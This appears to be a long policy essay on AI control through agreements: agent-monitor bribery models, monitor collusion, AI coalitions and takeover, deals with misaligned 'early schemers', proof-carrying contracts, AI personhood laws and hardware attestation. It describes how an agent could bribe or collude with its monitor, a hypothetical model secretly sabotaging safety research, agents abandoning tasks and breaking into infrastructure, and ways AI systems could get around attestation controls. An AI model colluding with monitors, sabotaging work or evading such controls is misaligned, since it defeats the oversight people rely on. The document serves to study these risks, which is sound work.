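The same reasoning applies to an AI agent and an AI monitor. Suppose the agent gains 10 if a fault in its work stays hidden, and the monitor has evidence of the fault. The agent would give up as much as 10 for the monitor's silence, but only a fraction *k* of that can reach the monitor as a bribe. People therefore need to offer the monitor a reward of at least 10*k* for an honest report.

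*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) provides a way to think about *k*. In its model of a regulator and a firm, the firm spends 1 + *λ* dollars to give the regulator one dollar's worth of benefit. The extra *λ* arises because a bribe risks legal sanctions, and because safer favours, such as entertainment, are worth less to the regulator than cash. So *k* equals 1/(1 + *λ*).

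| Cost to the agent of getting 1 to the monitor | *k* | Reward needed for an honest report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2 |

If people would lose 6 from the hidden fault, they are better off tolerating it than giving up 8 to hear about it. When *k* falls to 0.5, they give up only 5 for a report, so it is worth having.

Enforcement affects *k* because silence and payment usually happen at different times. If the agent promises to pay after the inspection, it has no reason to pay once the inspection is over. If it pays beforehand, the monitor can keep the bribe, report the fault anyway and collect the reward. A smart contract could hold the money and release it only if the inspection closes without a report, which would make the bribe reliable and raise *k*. If people deny the two systems this contract and the systems have no substitute, *k*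 falls towards 0.

People can also reduce what an agent gains from collusion. Laffont and Tirole find that the best response to possible collusion is to leave the firm less to gain from a favourable report. If the agent gains only 4 by hiding a fault, the reward need only be 4*k*. This weakens the agent's incentive to do good work, since its payoff depends less on how well it performs.

### More monitors, and what they know about each other

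Adding a second monitor can cut the reward needed to keep monitors honest by about half. Suppose two monitors each have evidence of the fault and either can expose it. The agent now has to bribe both out of the same 10. If people promise slightly more than 5*k* to whichever monitor reports first, the agent can't afford to match that offer for both.

Laffont's *Multiregulation and Development* (2000) describes a similar effect among government regulators. A regulator who refuses a bribe makes it harder for the firm to collude with the others, so splitting supervision between several regulators can make side contracts more costly. Laffont and Martimort's *Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior* (1999) shows that competition between regulators improves social welfare when they make offers the firm will accept whatever its private characteristics.

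This advantage disappears if the monitors collude with each other, because they can then bargain as one. Laffont's remedy is to give them different information. Suppose the monitor doesn't know whether the agent stands to gain 10 or 4. If it demands a bribe of 8 for its silence, an agent with only 4 to gain will refuse, even though a smaller bribe would have suited both. People who control what each system can see can create this uncertainty deliberately. This may be hard with copies of one model, because they share their training and may guess each other's position well.

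People stand to lose a lot if they can't prevent collusion at all. Laffont cites a model with one supervisor and one agent in which the principal then does just as well by letting the supervisor set the agent's contract. For AI systems, this would amount to putting the monitor in charge of the system it monitors.

### When denying enforcement does not help

The monitor's promise matters only if one side has to wait for the other to deliver. If the monitor can erase the only copy of the evidence at the moment the payment arrives, neither side has to trust the other. Banning enforceable pacts then doesn't change *k*. If *k* was 0.8, people still have to offer 8. To lower *k*, they would have to block the payment or keep a second copy of the evidence.

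Two systems that inspect each other can make a deal even more easily, because each can agree to stay silent about what it finds if the other does too. Laffont warns that supervisors who oversee one another can collude with little difficulty. A lab that asks two models to review each other's code creates this situation, and may do better to arrange the reviews in a chain so that no model reviews its own reviewer.

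Most favours in Tirole's account do not involve money. Workers make a foreman's life easier by not causing trouble, and defence contractors hire the officials who once dealt with them. No court enforces these exchanges, but people who expect to work together for years have reason to return favours. Tirole's remedies include moving supervisors between posts and hiring outside consultants, who have less time to build such relationships but often learn less about the organisation. The owner can also replace the supervisor's judgement with fixed rules, which leave less room for favours but also make less use of what the supervisor knows.

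A monitor that benefits from keeping a fault hidden doesn't need a bribe to stay silent. If both systems would benefit from a weakness in the lab's security, for example, people have to offer the monitor a reward for reporting it that is worth more to the monitor than the weakness is, whatever the value of *k*.

The case for the reward also depends on the monitor being unable to invent faults. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator can hide evidence but can't forge it. A monitor that could forge evidence might accuse honest agents to collect rewards, or demand payment from them for not accusing them. People would then need to check the evidence themselves before paying the reward.

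### Would AI systems side with each other or with people?

Some people hope to stay safe by playing misaligned AI systems against each other. Systems whose goals differ from ours will probably have different goals from each other too, so they have no obvious reason to be loyal to one another.

Members of an alliance don't have to be loyal to each other, as long as they expect to gain more together than apart and trust that they will divide the gains as agreed. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligent systems could establish this trust by reading each other's minds well enough to tell who will keep a deal. Two systems could also jointly build a third that both trust, and hand power to it in small steps. People could not take part on equal terms because they can't read an AI system's mind. If AI systems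 also communicate much faster than people do, they could agree on terms while people are still discussing their first offer.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* gives reasons to expect some AI systems to choose deals with people over pacts with other AI systems. It concerns misaligned systems that have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such a system could help a more capable successor take over and hope for a reward. But people can make it an explicit offer now, while the successor doesn't exist yet, can't negotiate, and may turn out to have different goals. The early system could try to shape those goals, but it would have to do so secretly, and the lab's failure to align the early system suggests that this is difficult.

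That advantage is smaller when several capable systems exist at once. Suppose five systems have a 50% chance of seizing control together and plan to divide everything equally. If each trusts the others to share, its expected gain is 10% of all resources. If it thinks there is only a 20% chance that the winners will honour the split, its expected gain falls to 2%. If people offer it 3% and it is 80% confident that they will keep their word, the offer is worth 2.4%. It would accept that offer if it distrusts its partners, but reject it if they are bound by a pact.

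These figures apply to a system that values every extra unit of resources equally. Some systems may want only a modest amount, and they would find a fairly safe offer from people much more attractive than a gamble on taking over.

People may also need only one informer. If each of the five systems has an independent 20% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that at least one does so is 67%. That falls to 20% if the systems are copies of one model and all decide alike. People must also be able to judge the informer's evidence. They could recognise stolen model weights, but they may be unable to settle a dispute between two AI systems about whether a proposed safety technique would leave people in charge.

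Historical analogies are inconclusive. European colonial powers sometimes coordinated against the peoples they colonised and sometimes fought each other with local allies, who did not always benefit. The case for denying pacts looks strongest while AI systems still find it hard to read each other. If they become as good at this as the essay predicts, people will have much less to withhold.

### Conflict without commitment

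AI systems that can't make binding agreements may fight instead. Goldstein's analysis concerns war between AI and humanity, but its bargaining model applies to any two parties. War destroys resources, so some peaceful division of those resources should always leave both sides better off. The parties may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if they can't trust each other to keep to the division.

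Suppose two AI systems dispute resources worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 10. War is therefore worth 40 to each, and both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than 40. Now suppose one system is growing stronger and will soon have an 80% chance of winning. War will then be worth 70 to it, so it will demand at least 70 and leave the other no more than 30. The other system expects this, so it prefers to fight now, while war is still worth 40 to it. Both would be better off if the growing system could bind itself to leave 45 to the other.

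Hammond and colleagues mention the theory that Germany's fear of a rising Russia was a major cause of the First World War. If Russia could have credibly promised not to expand its influence, Germany might have had less reason to fight. AI systems may face this problem more often than states do, because a new model or a larger computing cluster could change their relative power within months.

Such a conflict could harm people even if neither side targeted them, because the systems would probably be fighting over data centres, electricity and networks that people also use. The fighting may also be hard to contain. Human enemies have sometimes limited wars in ways both sides could recognise, such as sparing civilians or stopping at a border. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, which leaves fewer obvious limits for them to settle on.

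This cost is a reason to allow pacts, but it does not follow that AI systems should control the devices themselves. An institution could enforce a truce between two systems but refuse to enforce their agreement to attack somebody else. It could also prevent the collision in the commitment race by rejecting any demand incompatible with one it has already accepted.

### What people could buy from an AI system

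A ban on every agreement that involves an AI system's own interests would also rule out deals with people. Redwood Research illustrates the possible loss with a story set in 2028. A lab relies on a model called CoCo-Q, which is secretly misaligned but too weak to take over. CoCo-Q sabotages safety research, and nobody finds out. Its more capable successor is misaligned too, and eventually AI takes over. If the lab had offered CoCo-Q a good enough deal, the lab might have learned of the danger in time.

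In the proposed deal, the lab donates money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI system's interests. The system can direct the spending as long as it does no harm, and might choose a cause it cares about or computing time to reflect on its own values. Most of the money stays in escrow until people have better tools for judging whether the system kept its side of the deal. In return, the system stops its sabotage, demonstrates how it is misaligned and reports security flaws. It also reveals any signals it would use to collude with other systems, so the lab would be paying it to break its agreement with them.

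Redwood Research considers human credibility the main obstacle, since the lab could fake the whole arrangement. Negotiation is also riskier for the system than for the lab, because people may learn the system's secrets, while by default it remembers nothing of the conversation. A foundation separate from the lab would help, as would a public record of smaller deals that people have honoured.

In the bribery example, people can offer a smaller reward when their promise to pay is more credible. If the monitor believes with probability *c* that people will pay, the reward for an honest report must be at least 10*k*/*c*. That is 16 when *k* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, and about 2.2 if people reduce *k* to 0.2 and raise *c* to 0.9. They can make up for low credibility with a larger offer, but only to a point, since a system may doubt an offer that looks too generous. Under a general ban, *c* is 0,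 so no reward is large enough.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* is much more pessimistic about deals. Its main case is a young AI system that asks people to let it become superintelligent and promises them a share of the universe's resources in return. Once it has power, people can't punish it for breaking its word, and it probably won't value promises for their own sake. Even if it could bind itself, people couldn't tell it apart from a system that was lying or mistaken about its future self. It could offer them tools for reading its mind, but they couldn't know whether the tools worked.

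The essay compares people to the customers of a used-car salesman. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. The buyer should accept only if the car has more than an 80% chance of working. But a salesman who can tell which customers know nothing about cars will sell them the broken ones, so a customer who can't inspect the car has little reason to believe the chance is that high.

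The essay's example and Redwood's differ in who acts first. In the essay, people give up control and wait for the AI system to do its part. In Redwood's main example, the system does most of its part first, and people pay later, when they still have control and can check at least some of the work. For instance, engineers can confirm a security flaw before anyone pays. Redwood accepts that a promise never to attempt a takeover is much harder to verify. The essay acknowledges that weaker systems may keep their deals, but says a promise is unlikely to bind the smarter systems they later become. Both arguments therefore leave room for buying checkable help from early systems, but give people reason not to trade away control for a promise.

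### Can people allow their own deals and forbid the rest?

A rule that enforces deals between people and AI systems but not pacts between AI systems resembles a distinction in ordinary law. A court will enforce a buyer's employment contract but not a supplier's promise to bribe that buyer. The refusal protects the employer, who is not a party to the second agreement. In the bribery example, enforcing people's promises raises *c* and refusing to enforce the agent's promise lowers *k*, so both make it cheaper to keep the agent honest.

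A rule denying AI systems binding pacts is difficult to apply. A flat ban on contracts between AI systems would stop two purchasing agents from arranging a delivery for the companies that own them. The rule therefore has to depend on whose promise it is and whether the principals agreed to it, which is much harder to check than whether the parties are machines. Whether an AI system can legally be a party to a contract also affects who may sign for it.

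AI systems could also build a forbidden pact out of permitted deals. Suppose an agent has earned a donation from people and may choose where it goes. It could offer to send the money to the monitor's favourite cause if the monitor stays silent. The foundation would then deliver a bribe, even though each system has a deal only with people. The trustees would need to refuse any instruction that depends on what another AI system does. Fixing the recipient when people make the deal would also help, because the agent could no longer offer to redirect the money.

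The rule might also make AI systems less likely to believe people's promises. Redwood Research expects those promises to be more believable when people show real concern for AI systems' interests, and a system might take a one-sided rule as a sign that people lack that concern. People could reduce this risk by promptly honoring the deals they do allow and by explaining that they also refuse to enforce secret agreements between humans.

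Peace between AI systems is the hardest case, because people may be forbidding an agreement that protects them too. People could replace it with two deals of their own, one with each system. In the dispute over 100 units, each system would promise a human institution not to attack, and the institution would guarantee the weaker system 45 units. This works only if the institution can enforce the division against the stronger system, so the guarantee would offer very little protection if each system were more powerful than any human institution.

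## Can people run the systems that enforce agreements between AI agents?

People could approve agents' important agreements themselves, set terms that a machine enforces, or leave enforcement to the courts. Each method gives people some of the five powers and leaves the rest with the agents, with whoever runs the machine, or with nobody.

### Asking the user first

Sunehag (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *From Grind to Grasp* that developers should train agents to leave authority over agreements, commitments and project priorities with their users. Within a mandate from the user, an agent could do extensive work and direct other agents without asking for approval at every step. It would have to refer any commitment beyond the mandate back to the user.

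Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 a month on parts from five named suppliers, on standard delivery terms. The agent can place forty orders within those limits without asking the company. But if another buyer's agent proposes that the two never bid against each other, the purchasing agent has to ask, because its instructions don't cover that promise.

Sunehag starts by arguing that agents must find partners, assign roles and keep shared notes to organise themselves as a group, and that this work can produce goals no user set, including keeping the group going. One example is an incident that OpenAI and investigators at METR and Redwood Research reported in August 2026. Across hundreds of separate runs, OpenAI's agents used shared files as message boards. Some followed notes they found there and abandoned their own tasks for collective projects. In July this coordination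 led to break-ins at OpenAI's research infrastructure and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some expressed ethical hesitation, but this very rarely stopped them. The incident did not test Sunehag's proposal, but it is a reason to back up training with limits that an agent can't ignore, such as a bank account that blocks any order above the mandate.

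### Approval points and cancellation windows

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) combines human approval with other controls. Australia's Gradient Institute prepared the framework for the Australian government, and it covers agents that deal with each other across organisations. One danger is that an agent bargains in ways its principal never authorised. It might falsely claim to have finished a job, or build trust over many small deals and then cheat on a large one.

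To guard against this danger, the framework would have each organisation approve any irreversible or high-value transaction before its agent commits. The organisations would also agree in advance on arbitrators, standards of evidence and a period in which either side can contest or cancel a large deal. Their shared infrastructure would give agents commitment devices, such as smart contracts.

An organisation has to decide what counts as high-value. Suppose a review costs $10 of staff time, 1% of commitments are bad, and a reviewer catches half of the bad ones. Reviewing a commitment worth *V* dollars then saves 0.005*V* on average, so the review pays for itself only when *V* is above $2,000. But an agent could avoid review by splitting a $20,000 order into eleven smaller ones, so the limit has to apply to the running total as well as to each order.

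Reid and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in cancellation windows, which work only at human speed. Suppose a buyer has 48 hours to cancel, and agents resell the goods every ten minutes. The goods could change hands 288 times before the window closes, and cancelling the first sale would disrupt all the later ones. The organisations could make every resale conditional until the window closes, but that would slow the whole chain to human speed. Cancelling also can't reverse some acts, such as letting someone read a document.

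A smart contract that pays out immediately would make the cancellation window useless. The contract would have to hold the money until the window closes and let an arbitrator redirect it, which also makes the payment less certain. On the open internet, where agents may share no rules or arbitrator, an organisation can still approve its own agent's actions, but it has no agreed way to cancel a deal.

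Approval also does little for people outside the agreement. Reid and colleagues point out that when pricing agents collude, the organisations that deploy them usually benefit at consumers' expense, so a company might approve a pact against its own customers. The framework therefore has the operator of a shared marketplace watch for suspicious patterns, such as prices that move together, and suspend the agents involved.

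A user who approves an agent's commitments decides whom the agent may deal with and on what terms, and can veto a deal. But the user may have to make these decisions using information that comes mainly from the agent. Approval also doesn't assure the other side that the user will keep the agreement, so someone else has to enforce it.

### A contract that checks every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that enforces an agreement while the agent is working. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will not break the agreement. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

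In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses that must hold at every moment:

- The travel agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the designated consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock holds the passport and, in a separate escrow, the agency's 300-euro fee. The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through a short list of tools, such as one that books a hotel. No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties choose an "expert" when they sign. Here the expert is an AI model with a fixed prompt, which rates hotels from photos and reviews.

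The agent in the example is not very honest. The table lists some of its requests in order.

| What the agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Rejected, because the hotel has no qualifying rating |
| Ask the expert to rate the Belvedere, then ask again | The rating is 5 both times, because the Airlock keeps the first answer |
| Have the Hotel Aurora rated, then book it for 900 euros | Accepted, because the rating is 8 and the budget allows it |
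| Send the passport to an address in an email posing as the visa office | Rejected, because the address is not the consulate's |
| Collect the fee before the consulate has granted the visa | Rejected, because the work is not finished |
| Collect the fee after the visa and all three nights are confirmed | Accepted, and the agency receives 300 euros |

The Airlock only has to check whether the proof is present and correct, so it doesn't need to detect the agency's conflict of interest or the fake email.

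### What the agent has to prove

The Airlock works out the statement to be proved, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. Let *C*(*s*) mean that every clause holds when the world is in state *s*. Each tool comes with a model that lists the states *s*′ that could occur during or after its use, starting from *s*. The agent sees only part of the current state, so its proof has to cover every state *s* that matches what it sees and satisfies *C*. For each of these, it must prove two things:

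1. The model lists at least one possible *s*′.
2. *C*(*s*′) is true for every *s*′ on the list.

The second condition is the safety requirement. The first keeps that requirement from being met trivially. If the model did not cover a certain use of the tool, its list would be empty, and any claim about everything on an empty list is true.

The proof for the budget clause is simple arithmetic. After the agent has committed 900 euros, a booking capped at *m* euros can raise the total to at most 900 + *m*. The agent has to prove that this total is no more than 2,000, so it can spend up to 1,100 on the next booking. If the contract did not let the agent see whether the first hotel had added a fee of up to 50 euros, the agent would have to allow for the fee and spend no more than 1,050.

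The world can change while the agent looks for a proof. The Airlock therefore repeatedly runs a control routine that checks the state and can end the contract. The agent specifies how many rounds of this routine its proof allows for, and the Airlock discards the request if more rounds have passed. The routine returns the escrow to the family if the consulate refuses the visa or the 30-day deadline is about to pass.

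The agent has to find a proof, which can be hard, but checking the proof is easy. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout the contract whatever the agent does, if certain assumptions about the rest of the system are true. This guarantees safety but not success, because an agent that never finds a proof breaks no clause but also never completes its task, such as booking a hotel.

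### What the family still has to trust

The family needs to trust the proof checker, the rest of the Airlock's software and the barrier that keeps the agent inside, but not the agency or its agent. Both parties can use remote attestation to check which software is running.

The proofs also depend on the tool models being accurate. If the payment service charges more than the booking tool's model allows, the agent can supply a correct proof and the family can still lose more than 2,000 euros. A confirmation in the Airlock's records is little use if the hotel gives the room to someone else. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties list each assumption, name who is responsible for it, and agree on what happens if it fails.

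The expert is another weak point, because a hotel could write its description to get a higher rating from the AI model that assesses it. Also, if the agent runs on a model provider's servers, the provider receives whatever the agent sees, even though the Airlock checks every action. That may include the family's emails, but not the passport's contents, which the Airlock hides from the agent.

Even a perfectly enforced contract may not be the one the family wanted. Suppose the agent books three nonrefundable nights and the consulate then refuses the visa. The family gets its 300 euros back, but no clause requires the hotels to return the rest. Ciliberto and colleagues propose AI assistants that would look for such outcomes before anyone signs and explain the clauses in plain language.

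### Who controls an Airlock

Anyone may host an Airlock. The parties, which don't have to be people, check what software it runs, not who runs it. The client doesn't approve the final payment. The Airlock releases the escrow once the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa has been granted. This protects the agency from a client who refuses to pay for finished work, but it also means no person has to look at the result.

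The same features would also suit a pact between AI systems, such as the bribe that an agent pays its monitor to hide a fault. If the Airlock held the bribe in escrow and had a tool for reading the inspection record, it would pay the monitor as reliably as it pays the travel agency. The clauses protect the parties to the agreement, which don't include the people the monitor is supposed to protect.

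Ciliberto and colleagues recognise this danger. They suggest that some contracts could require extra approval or disclosure, but say that institutions should decide which agreements to permit. To turn an Airlock into a human-held device, institutions would need rules for each of the five powers.

| Power | Airlock as designed | With added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Anyone who can find or run an Airlock | Registered agents, on licensed hosts |
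| Which terms it accepts | Any terms the parties can write formally | Approved templates, or terms that a reviewer has signed |
| Who sees the evidence | Both parties | Both parties, and a regulator or court on demand |
| Who enforces | The Airlock, automatically | A licensed Airlock, automatically |
| Who may override | Nobody, apart from conditions set at signing | A court, through a stop condition in every contract |

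A regulator could license hosts much as it licenses banks. Because the software is open, people or AI systems could still run unlicensed copies, so the licence would matter only if other services checked for it. Banks, for example, could accept payment instructions only from licensed Airlocks. The design already depends on a similar check, since the payment service has to reject instructions that lack the Airlock's credentials. But licensing would do little to control exchanges between agents that need no bank or other outside service, such as trades of stolen data.

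A public register could support the rule on parties. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent register that ties each AI system to an identified person or company, and a way to revoke the system's authority. An Airlock could block a contract unless both agents are registered and both principals have signed. This would stop an agent from signing in secret, but it wouldn't stop two principals who both want a harmful deal. The paper also lists agents outside its framework as a limitation.

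Someone also has to review the contract terms. An Airlock already checks a certificate before a contract starts, so a regulator could require the certificate to carry a human reviewer's signature. Suppose agents propose 10,000 contracts a day and 98% of them fit a template that people have already approved. Reviewing the other 200 at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, about a day's work for seven reviewers. The templates would have to limit what can trigger a payment, because a bribe to the monitor would also fit a general "payment on completion" template.

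The Airlock logs its readings and every accepted request with its proof. A court could use this log to reconstruct what happened, if the law gave it access. Courts would also need a way to intervene. The travel contract ends if the consulate refuses the visa, and a signed court order could also end a contract and return the escrow. Large payments could wait two days to allow time to obtain an order. The parties would have to accept these conditions when they sign, because nobody can add them later. If a court held this power instead of the client, the agency would keep most of its protection against nonpayment.

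It is not yet clear how practical this is. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their theorems in Lean, but they develop the system for one agent under one contract. They leave to later work the questions of how often agents can find proofs in time and whether the system completes enough useful work to justify its cost. The added rules would raise that cost, and the burden would be heaviest for small deals.

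### What courts do with contracts made by software

Courts already hold all five powers over ordinary contracts. They decide who can be a party, refuse unlawful terms, demand evidence, order payment and set agreements aside. But they are slow, and they act only when somebody brings a case. Blycha and colleagues mention a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, including the Hugging Face break-in. The state filed it about four months after an attack that software carried out at machine speed. It alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

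When two AI agents make a deal, the law generally attributes it to the people behind them. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Under it, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the software did. The parties can agree on who the software's actions are attributed to. If they don't, the actions are attributed to the person who used the software to take them. A model law is a template for legislation and binds nobody until a country enacts it.

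The model law also covers unexpected actions by agents. Suppose a seller's agent malfunctions and offers a $20,000 machine for $20. The buyer can't hold the seller to that price if the seller could not reasonably have expected the offer and the buyer knew or should have known this. Without such a rule, an agent could profit by searching for flaws in other agents and enforcing the deals that result.

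In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Holding principals responsible for what their agents say gives them a reason to supervise those agents, but it works poorly when an agent makes a promise for its own ends. A court could hold the principal to a promise it never wanted, or find that there was no contract. Nobody could sue the agent, because it is not a legal person.

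### State laws against AI personhood

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists four US states with laws that bar AI from legal personhood: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho enacted its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals, the environment and inanimate objects. Utah's law forbids government bodies from granting legal personhood to AI systems or recognising them as legal persons.

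Tennessee followed in 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), its law excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", and passed 26 to 6 in the state senate and 93 to 2 in the house.

Other states have considered similar laws. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (June 2026) reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, and that bills were pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from personhood and also declare them nonsentient. AI Frontiers describes bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin that would stop AI systems from owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm.

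*Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts bills in twelve states since 2022. It argues that legislators should not make a lasting decision on personhood yet, because it could have both benefits and drawbacks.

These laws make it harder for an AI system to enforce a pact in court in its own name, though it generally couldn't do so before. They don't restrict an Airlock or a smart contract, which pays out without a judge. The laws also affect deals between people and AI systems, because an AI system can't sue a lab that breaks its promise. A foundation like the one in Redwood Research's proposal would have to be the legal party instead.

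### Companies that AI systems run

*How to Count AIs* (2026) takes the opposite approach and proposes a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. People would create and own it, but AI systems would run it. An A-corp could hold property, make enforceable contracts, and sue and be sued.

The proposal addresses the difficulty of holding an AI system responsible when it is hard to determine which system acted. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to improve a home network. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies, and one of them gains access to a network without authorisation. By the time anyone notices, most of these systems have stopped running. With an A-corp, nobody has to work out which copy was responsible, because any act under the company's identity legally counts as the company's act.

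Cryptographic keys determine who can act for the company. When people set up an A-corp, an AI system receives an "owner" key, which lets it spend the company's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits. It can issue tokens that grant limited powers to other systems. One copy of it might be allowed to inspect the network settings but not change them, while another could approve purchases of up to $100. A bank or supplier checks the token before accepting an order, and the signatures leave a record that lets investigators trace orders to the company. The company's human owners would have to disclose their names.

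The owners could normally lose only what they had invested. A court could make them pay more if they had ordered the wrongdoing, used the company to hide fraud or given it too little money to pay its debts. The main sanction, however, falls on the company. An AI system needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so the threat of losing them should influence what it does, even if it has no concern for the law.

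This threat is limited by what the company owns. Suppose breaking a contract would earn an A-corp 100, and a court would catch it one time in four. The penalty has to be above 400 to make keeping the contract the better choice, but an A-corp with assets of 150 can lose only 150. Regulators could require minimum capital, or trading partners could ask for a deposit.

Punishment can also fail to deter agents that share goals. The paper gives the example of twin sisters who are both happy as long as either gets what she wants. Punishing one does not deter them, because she can pass her money to the other and take the blame. Two A-corps run by copies of one model could do the same. Courts would have to recognise that the two companies act as one and make both pay. The cost of registering and funding each company would discourage AI systems from setting up large numbers of them, but it would not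 stop a few companies from cooperating.

A-corps would give AI systems a lawful way to bind each other. A court would enforce a contract between two A-corps even if no human owner had read it. People would keep considerable power over such contracts, since the state would register the companies, and judges could demand records, refuse unlawful terms and seize assets. They would have much less control over the terms, because the AI system with the owner key could sign anything lawful. A lawful contract can still work against the owners, as when two A-corps sign a long supply contract that mainly keeps both of them in business.

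The personhood laws may not rule out A-corps, since the legal person would be a company, not an AI system. But the bills that bar AI systems from corporate office would probably prevent an AI system from running one alone. Human officers could hold the owner key and issue limited tokens to the AI systems. A token would work like the mandate in Sunehag's proposal, except that the bank would reject any payment beyond the token's limits, even if the agent had not learned to ask first.

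## Can people hold the keys to hardware verification?

Courts, banks and licensed Airlocks can refuse to enforce an agreement between two AI systems. The systems may not need them if each can prove to the other which program it is running. Showing the code isn't enough, because a system can display one file while running another.

Many chips contain a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area that shields a program from the machine's owner. The chip can produce a remote attestation, a signed statement about the program in the enclave. Chip makers control several parts of this process, so people could in principle decide who gets to use it.

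### How a chip proves which program it is running

Attestation relies on digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. For example, a buyer's agent could use attestation to confirm that a seller's agent is running an agreed trading program.

1. The chip maker puts a private key in the seller's chip. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, fuses the key into the chip during manufacture and never exposes it to software.
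2. The maker issues a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate leads back to the maker's own root key, so a buyer who trusts the maker has a reason to trust the chip.
3. When the trading program loads, the chip computes a measurement, which is a short string calculated from the program's code. Changing a single character of the code produces a different measurement.
4. The buyer's agent sends a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the measurement, so the seller can't reuse an old statement.
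5. The buyer's agent checks the certificate, the signature and the random number. It then compares the measurement with that of the agreed program.

If everything matches, the buyer's agent has good evidence that a genuine chip launched the agreed program. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the chip's security and on trust in its maker.

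Jin, Duan and colleagues tested this process with AI agents in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). A developer might keep its agent secret but claim that a public safety filter, or guardrail, screens everything the agent writes. The researchers put the filter in an Amazon enclave and loaded the private agent after the chip had measured the filter. Each reply came with an attestation that also covered the user's question and the reply.

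They then tried 210 times to cheat by changing a line of the filter's code, a byte of the attestation or the text of a reply, and the checks caught every attempt. Running the agent and filter in the enclave took 25% to 38% longer than running them normally. Producing an attestation took about a tenth of a second, and checking it took five thousandths of a second. The server cost about 18 times as much, but still only 19 cents an hour. Any user could check the proof offline, without asking the developer or an inspector.

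### What the proof leaves out

An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show how it will behave. If the program is as short as DupocBot, the buyer can read the code and work out what it will do. A measurement can also cover every parameter of a neural network, which establishes which network is running, but nobody can yet work out from those parameters how the network will act in every situation.

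The guardrail experiment had a similar limit. The content filter caught only 54% of unsafe material in tests, so proof that the filter ran did not show that a reply was safe. A malicious developer could also study the public filter and look for ways around it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof that the filter ran as proof of safety.

Attestation is more useful when someone has already examined the program. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how an auditor could inspect secret code and publish its findings together with the code's measurement. Customers could then confirm that they are dealing with the audited program without seeing its code, though they must still trust the auditor's judgement.

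Two copies of one AI model may not need an auditor to cooperate. Matching measurements show that two programs are identical, and Tennenholtz's CliqueBot cooperates with any program identical to itself. The measurements would have to cover the copies' instructions as well as their parameters, since a copy with different instructions may act differently. A model could then recognise its own copy without understanding how either works.

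Attestation can also cover an agent's conduct. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system for AI agents on supercomputers that attests whether their observed actions stayed within the limits of their authorised jobs. The system also looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster. This evidence covers past actions, so it would be more useful for supporting a penalty than for supporting a promise about the future.

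### Where people have leverage

*TrustMee* (2026) follows a standard model in which the verifier, the party that checks an attestation, needs information from "endorsers" and "reference value providers". The chip's maker often fills both roles, by vouching for the hardware and publishing the measurements of approved firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip. Each role gives whoever fills it some control over verification.

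| Point of control | What its holder can do | How AI systems might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | Refuse certificates to new chips | Use chips that already have certificates |
| Revocation list | Declare a chip's certificate invalid | Ignore the list |
| Expected measurements | Stop publishing them | Use saved values |
| Firmware updates | Change what the chip will sign, and for whom | Refuse the update, if the chip still works without it |
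| Checking service | Refuse to answer | Check the statement themselves, if they can read it |

Revocation is a limited control because two AI systems could keep using a chip after its maker revokes its certificate. A bank has good reason to reject a revoked certificate, since a thief may have the key. But if the maker revokes a certificate only to stop the two systems from dealing with each other, the chip is as trustworthy as before.

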